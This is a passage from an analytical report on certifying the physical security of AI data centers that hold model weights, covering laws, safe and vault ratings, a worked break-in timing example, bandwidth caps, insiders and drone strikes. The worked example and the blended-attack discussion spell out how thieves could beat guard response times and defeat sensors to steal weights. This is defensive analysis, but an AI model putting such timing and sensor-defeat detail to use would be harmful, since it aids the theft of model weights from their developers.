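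Another part of the act, Section 1533, requires a framework by June 2027 for assessing the AI models the Pentagon develops or buys. It must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, the Pentagon will probably give safety less attention in this framework than the text suggests. In its view, Congress and the Pentagon agree more on security, which improves the prospects for Section 1513.

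Members of Congress have also made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers apply to models rather than buildings. Evaluators might notice flaws in physical security, but whether they could inspect a rented data center or order a break-in test there would depend on the final text.

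### The case for voluntary certification

Developers don't have to wait for any of these laws. Mitch and colleagues rate industry certification poorly on security and compliance, but they also see advantages. Developers' engineers know which protections work and which only slow research down, so they might write better requirements than a regulator and update them sooner. Companies that helped write the rules may take them more seriously. An agreement among four or five leading developers would cover most of the models that a foreign state would want to steal.

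The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments gives some evidence that companies will pay for certificates the law does not require. Redspin surveyed defense contractors in the summer of 2026, after or around the time of the pause, and 78.2 percent said they already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that three-quarters saw value in a Level 2 certificate beyond eligibility for contracts, most often because it independently confirmed their security. Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer.

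Many of the contractors also had customers who still wanted the certificate. Only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said that the larger companies they supply had paused their own CMMC requirements. Banks, hospitals and governments that buy AI services could put similar pressure on developers by asking for a physical security certificate in their contracts. The certificate would have to cover the sites holding the weights, since a developer could otherwise certify only its best-guarded building.

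Voluntary certification is weakest when a member fails. The consortium would have to announce that one of the companies funding it had lost its certificate, and that company could resign. Other developers might then decide it was safer not to join.

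## Whether a tested grade can be defined for a computing site

Whoever certifies AI sites will need something definite to certify. The schemes in the earlier sections examine quite different things, and only some of them involve damaging anything:

| Scheme | What assessors examine | Assumed attacker | Does testing do damage? | Who decides | What triggers renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 687 and UL 608 | Samples of safes, vault doors and panels | Two people with listed tools and a fixed time | Yes | UL | Design changes; review every seven years |
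| EN 1143-1 and LPS 1175 | Samples of safes, strongrooms, doors and fences | One or two people with tools from a list | Yes | A certifier, such as ECB or BRE Global | For ECB, four years, or a change in the standard, design or materials |
| US containers and SCIFs | Container designs; finished rooms | Fixed times for containers; local threats for rooms | Containers only | GSA; an accrediting official | For rooms, five years or a major change |
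| FIPS 140-3 | One version of a cryptographic module | None; a list of required defenses | Sometimes | NIST and its Canadian partner | A changed version or a new standard |
| Nuclear exercises | A working plant and its guards | A secret design basis threat | No, attackers simulate it | The NRC | A new three-year cycle |
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | All of a developer's protection for its weights | Five categories, from amateurs to leading states | No | Nobody | None |
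| SL5 draft | An AI site and its network | The most capable states | No | The company's own security officer | No date for the building |
| Data center certificates and the NIST draft | Management, uptime or access; the NIST draft awards nothing | Usually none | No | Private auditors and certifiers | For ISO/IEC 27001, three years, with yearly visits |

None of the eight schemes produces a measured resistance time for a complete site, so an AI grade could not simply copy one of them. Testers carry out destructive tests on products but not on finished buildings. The nuclear exercises come closest to testing a whole site, but the attackers only simulate blowing up the doors.

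### Parts that testers can grade from samples

Walls, doors, cages and storage cabinets are the easier parts of a computing site to grade, because a factory makes many of each to the same design. A laboratory can test one to destruction and apply the result to the rest.

The openings that a data hall needs for power, cooling and fiber make a tested grade harder to define, but not impossible. Safes in cash machines also need openings so that they can work while locked. The European Certification Body suggests that laboratories attack the banknote slot and any cable holes that the machine leaves unblocked. A manufacturer could submit a server cabinet for similar testing, with its coolant pipes and cables in place.

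The same guide includes a test for covert theft from a bank's night safe, where customers drop off cash after hours. The testers get the code or key a customer would have and try to fish out a deposit without leaving marks an expert could find. A spy with a contractor's badge would attempt something similar at a storage rack.

A sample grade should remain valid through most changes inside a hall, because replacing a server does not weaken the wall around it. But an operator who moves from air to liquid cooling will need new pipes, and cutting holes for them weakens the wall, which may then no longer match the specimen that the laboratory attacked. One solution would be to test the wall with a standard sleeve for pipes and cables, and to allow no other openings.

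### Why the whole site needs other evidence

Each site is unique, so testers cannot destroy a sample and certify the rest. They also cannot do much damage to a running site, because sawing through a wall could fill the hall with dust and cutting a power cable could stop a training run.

Nuclear regulators have the same problem. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, recommends a mix of methods in its guidance on evaluating site protection. Laboratories attack sample barriers, engineers try out sensors and locks on separate test beds, and analysts simulate attacks that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. If nobody can test a particular barrier, evaluators can use results from similar ones. The mock data centers that the SL5 Task Force is building might serve as test beds for AI sites.

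Analysts then combine the results by listing the routes an intruder could take and estimating, for each, the chance that guards would arrive in time. The lowest of these estimates is the measure of the site's protection, and the IAEA considers the whole design inadequate if it is too low, however high the others are.

It allows checklists as a first step, and says operators should correct any missing measures before the more expensive tests begin. But it describes a checklist as a limited guide to whether the protection works. Most existing data center audits are closer to a checklist than to a performance test.

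The IAEA suggests averaging a barrier's delay over several tests, which is reasonable for a simulation. For a certificate, the certifier should probably publish the shortest time instead, as European laboratories do for safes, because about half of all attacks might be faster than the average.

A site's grade would also have to be renewed more often than a safe's. The IAEA calls for all protection equipment to be tested at least once a year, and for operators to check that any change works as designed. At an AI site, that could mean testing alarms and guards every year and reinspecting barriers only when someone alters them. The fixed-software sites that RAND proposes for running finished models would need fewer of these checks than a research cluster.

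### A worked example of delay and copying

A site's delay is therefore calculated from tested parts. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design manual, gives sample figures for a break-in. Climbing the fence takes 8 to 10 seconds, breaching the building's outer door takes one to two minutes, and breaching a hardened inner door takes two to four minutes. The intruders then work inside for three minutes. The manual's total is 8 minutes 39 seconds, which matches the sum of these times, using the middle of each range, plus a 60-second run across 600 feet of open ground.

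Suppose two thieves take this route to a data hall, with these assumptions:

- One storage rack holds a complete, unencrypted two-terabyte copy of a model.
- The thieves can pull out the drives in three minutes, or attach a device and copy the files at 10 gigabits a second.
- Guards reach the rack five minutes after the first alarm, the SCIF limit for open storage.
- A door alarm goes off when the door opens, and a fence alarm when someone starts to climb.
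- The thieves leave the way they came. Walking inside the building takes no time.

Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so copying takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table gives the minutes and seconds from the first alarm:

| First alarm | Drives out of the rack | Thieves off the site with the drives | Copying finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall door | 3:00 | 4:09 | 26:40 |
| Outer door | 6:00 | 7:09 | 29:40 |
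| Fence | 8:39 | 9:48 | 32:19 |

If only the hall door has an alarm, the thieves are over the fence with the drives 51 seconds before the guards arrive. With the same walls and doors but an alarm on the outer door, the guards arrive a minute before the drives are out.

A locked cage around the rack would help in the first case, but a stronger hall door would not, because the thieves are already through the door when the alarm goes off. A cage rated C5 under LPS 1175 should add five minutes against one person with tool kit C, though two people with heavier tools could get through sooner.

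If guards take fifteen minutes to respond, the longest time allowed for closed storage, the thieves escape with the drives in every row. The guards would still interrupt the copying.

Copying time depends heavily on the speed of the link. If the thieves' device can record at 100 gigabits a second, copying two terabytes takes 2 minutes 40 seconds, less time than pulling out the drives. A smaller model also takes less time to copy. The 1.56 terabytes that Willison gives for Kimi K3 would take about 21 minutes at the slower speed. Guards who interrupt the copying after five minutes at that speed still have to seize the device, which could already hold 375 gigabytes, almost a fifth of the two-terabyte model.

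### How much margin the example has

The one-minute margin with the outer-door alarm disappears if the hall door lasts two minutes instead of three, which is still within the manual's range. The thieves would then remove the drives just as the guards arrive. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, of Sandia National Laboratories, criticize the traditional method of adding up delays because it barely accounts for uncertainty. The method also ignores how people become less efficient as they do one task after another. This loss of efficiency should slow the thieves down, but a planner would be unwise to count on it.

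Alarms can also fail. In the example, an alarm at the hall door comes too late, so a timely alarm must come from the fence or the outer door. Suppose the fence sensor detects 80 percent of intruders and the outer door sensor detects 90 percent. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of a timely alarm is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 98 percent.

A hacker who can silence both sensors makes that figure meaningless. The IAEA calls this kind of combined attack a blended attack and recommends testing for it, for example by simulating false camera images sent to the alarm station. A certifier who tested the sensors one at a time would miss the problem.

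Proving that a sensor is reliable takes many tests. The IAEA gives the example of requiring 85 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. A sensor that detects only 85 percent of intruders has about a 5 percent chance (0.85¹⁹) of detecting 19 in a row. Testers would therefore need at least 19 attempts, and if they stopped at 19, the sensor would have to detect every one.

### What a bandwidth cap adds

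Capping outgoing network bandwidth helps against a remote thief but does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. The reasoning is much the same as for a wall. The alarm is a rise in traffic, the delay is the time needed to send the file, and the response is to cut the connection.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary limits of this kind around the systems that hold its weights. The weights are so large that, under these limits, security systems can notice and block the unusual traffic before a full copy has left. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

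At 10 gigabits a second, staff would have 27 minutes to notice and stop the theft of a two-terabyte model. If they might need a full day, the site would have to cap the transfer rate at 185 megabits a second or less.

The cap applies only at the boundary. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, machines inside a training cluster exchange so much data that ordinary monitoring may not keep up. A thief who copied files to a device inside the hall might therefore trigger no traffic alarm, leaving the door sensors as the only warning.

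### An illustrative certificate

The certificate below is an illustration with invented results, and no organization issues one like it. It covers the theft of weights stored in one data hall. It excludes theft over a network, sabotage, theft by staff who may lawfully copy the weights, and military attack.

| Mark | Result | Evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced entry | Six minutes from the first alarm to removal of the drives, by the weakest route, for two people with portable power tools | Laboratory attacks on samples; inspection of the finished hall | A new opening or different door; otherwise five years |
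| Undetected entry | Testers reached a storage rack unnoticed in 4 of 19 attempts | Visits by testers posing as cleaners and technicians | One year |
| Emanations | No usable signal at the site boundary | Measurements with the hall at full load | New types of equipment, or a change in the boundary |
| Exercised response | Guards arrived within five minutes in 9 of 10 drills; the slowest took seven | Unannounced alarms on ordinary day and night shifts | One year, or a new guard company |

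Suppose the certifier instead scored each mark out of five and published the average. The hall might get 4 for forced entry, 1 for undetected entry, 5 for emanations and 4 for response. Its average of 3.5 would look good, even though a spy dressed as a cleaner has about a one in five chance of reaching the weights on each visit.

Publishing only the lowest score would be more honest, but a customer would not know whether the hall needed better badge checks or better shielding. The same weakness also matters more at some sites than others. A poor score for emanations may not worry a developer that owns the land for a mile around its hall, but it should greatly worry one that shares a building.

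Within a single mark, the lowest result is the right one to use, because an intruder needs only one weak door, however strong the others are.

A reader can also combine separate marks. In the illustration, thieves need six minutes and the slowest guards took seven, so in that drill the thieves would have removed the drives before the guards arrived. A pair of letter grades would hide this. The certificate should therefore list the times, the counts and the testers' tools, even if the certifier adds a simpler label for the public.

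The response mark is weaker than it looks because an alarm drill tests only whether guards reach the attackers in time. The IAEA treats the chance that they can then stop the attackers as a separate probability. Finding out whether two guards could stop six armed people would take a full exercise or a simulation. But drills are cheap enough to repeat often, and the guards get no advance warning, as they do with the NRC's exercises. Drills would still need careful planning so that armed guards don't mistake a tester for a real intruder.

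The emanations mark would probably be the hardest to introduce. Laboratories can measure the signals, but someone would have to publish a limit on them, and the government's assessments of what an eavesdropper can do are partly secret.

### Military attack

One objection is that a state with missiles and drones can attack a site without breaking in. Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf caused structural damage and interrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

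*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets and threatened the planned Stargate site in the Emirates. Help Net Security reports that Iran did not carry out the threat against Stargate.

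The objection is correct that a TL-30 or C5 rating does not measure resistance to drones, and the certificate should state this exclusion prominently. Engineers can test how structures withstand explosives, and an operator in a dangerous region might want a separate blast rating. Air defense is a job for governments, as it is at nuclear plants. Operators can reduce the damage by protecting or moving exposed cooling equipment and generators, as WilmerHale recommends.

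Burglary grades may still be useful, because a drone can destroy a copy of the weights but cannot steal it. A state that wants to use the model still needs a spy, a hacker or a raiding party. A developer with a second copy elsewhere could recover the model after a strike.

Serious damage to a site may increase the risk of theft. Walls may have holes, alarms may have no power, and unvetted repair crews may be working next to readable drives. After any such damage, a certifier should suspend the forced-entry and response marks until someone has inspected the site.

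Certification probably won't solve owners' insurance problem either. WilmerHale advises them to check their policies for war exclusions, and a discount for tested barriers would do little for an owner whose policy did not cover the strike.

### Insiders and networks

A more common objection is that most thieves would not need to break through a wall, because they could attack over a network or get help from someone with permission to enter. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* warns that short-term contractors often swap servers in data centers shared by several companies, and could plant a device or an altered part.

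The undetected-entry mark partly addresses this, because testers can pose as those contractors. It would not cover a trusted researcher who copies files as part of the job. Developers have to manage that risk by limiting access and requiring two people to approve each copy, and a physical certifier is the wrong body to judge those controls.

Insiders can also bypass a good wall by moving what it protects. The IAEA suggests analyzing a case in which an employee moves nuclear material out of its authorized place for an outside accomplice to collect. Similarly, an engineer could copy AI model weights to a test server in an ordinary office, and a burglar could steal the server. The hall's certificate would remain accurate, but it would no longer show how well the developer protects the model. An auditor would therefore need to confirm where all the copies are, including any on the researchers'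 laptops that Thiergart mentioned.

Physical security also becomes more important as network security improves. Once a developer limits its outgoing traffic so that stealing a model over the network takes months, a thief who can carry a drive out of the building in ten minutes has a much better route. A developer with an unprotected network would waste its money on a vault, so physical grades make most sense for developers that have already dealt with the easier digital attacks.

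### Open-weight models

The last objection is that model weights may not be worth keeping secret for long. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the models that companies keep private. Notebookcheck reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third on one public leaderboard for agent tasks and eleventh on another for text, behind Claude Fable and other closed models.

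If a thief could download an equally good model within a few months, a secure hall that takes years to build looks like a poor investment. This is a strong argument against expensive protection for a developer whose models are only slightly ahead and which has no better model in reserve.

It is weaker for the leading developers. Public leaderboards cover released models, but the leading companies also have stronger unreleased ones. Thiergart and colleagues mainly want to protect models that do AI research inside the company, where a lead of a few months could be enough to develop the next model before a rival catches up. Even a short lead in cybersecurity may be valuable to an attacker while defenders lack the same ability.

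The hall also outlasts the model, so over ten years the same walls might protect twenty successive models, each valuable for six months. The hall's need for protection against sabotage does not depend on how quickly the weights lose value, because a wrecked cluster is expensive no matter what models others have released.

A short useful life can make the weights easier to protect, because a bandwidth cap only has to delay a thief until the model is no longer worth stealing. For a two-terabyte model that stays valuable for two years, the cap would have to be about a quarter of a megabit a second. If the model stays valuable for six months, the cap can be one megabit a second, which leaves four times as much bandwidth for ordinary work. The developer could also move old models out of the most secure hall once equally capable ones are free to download.
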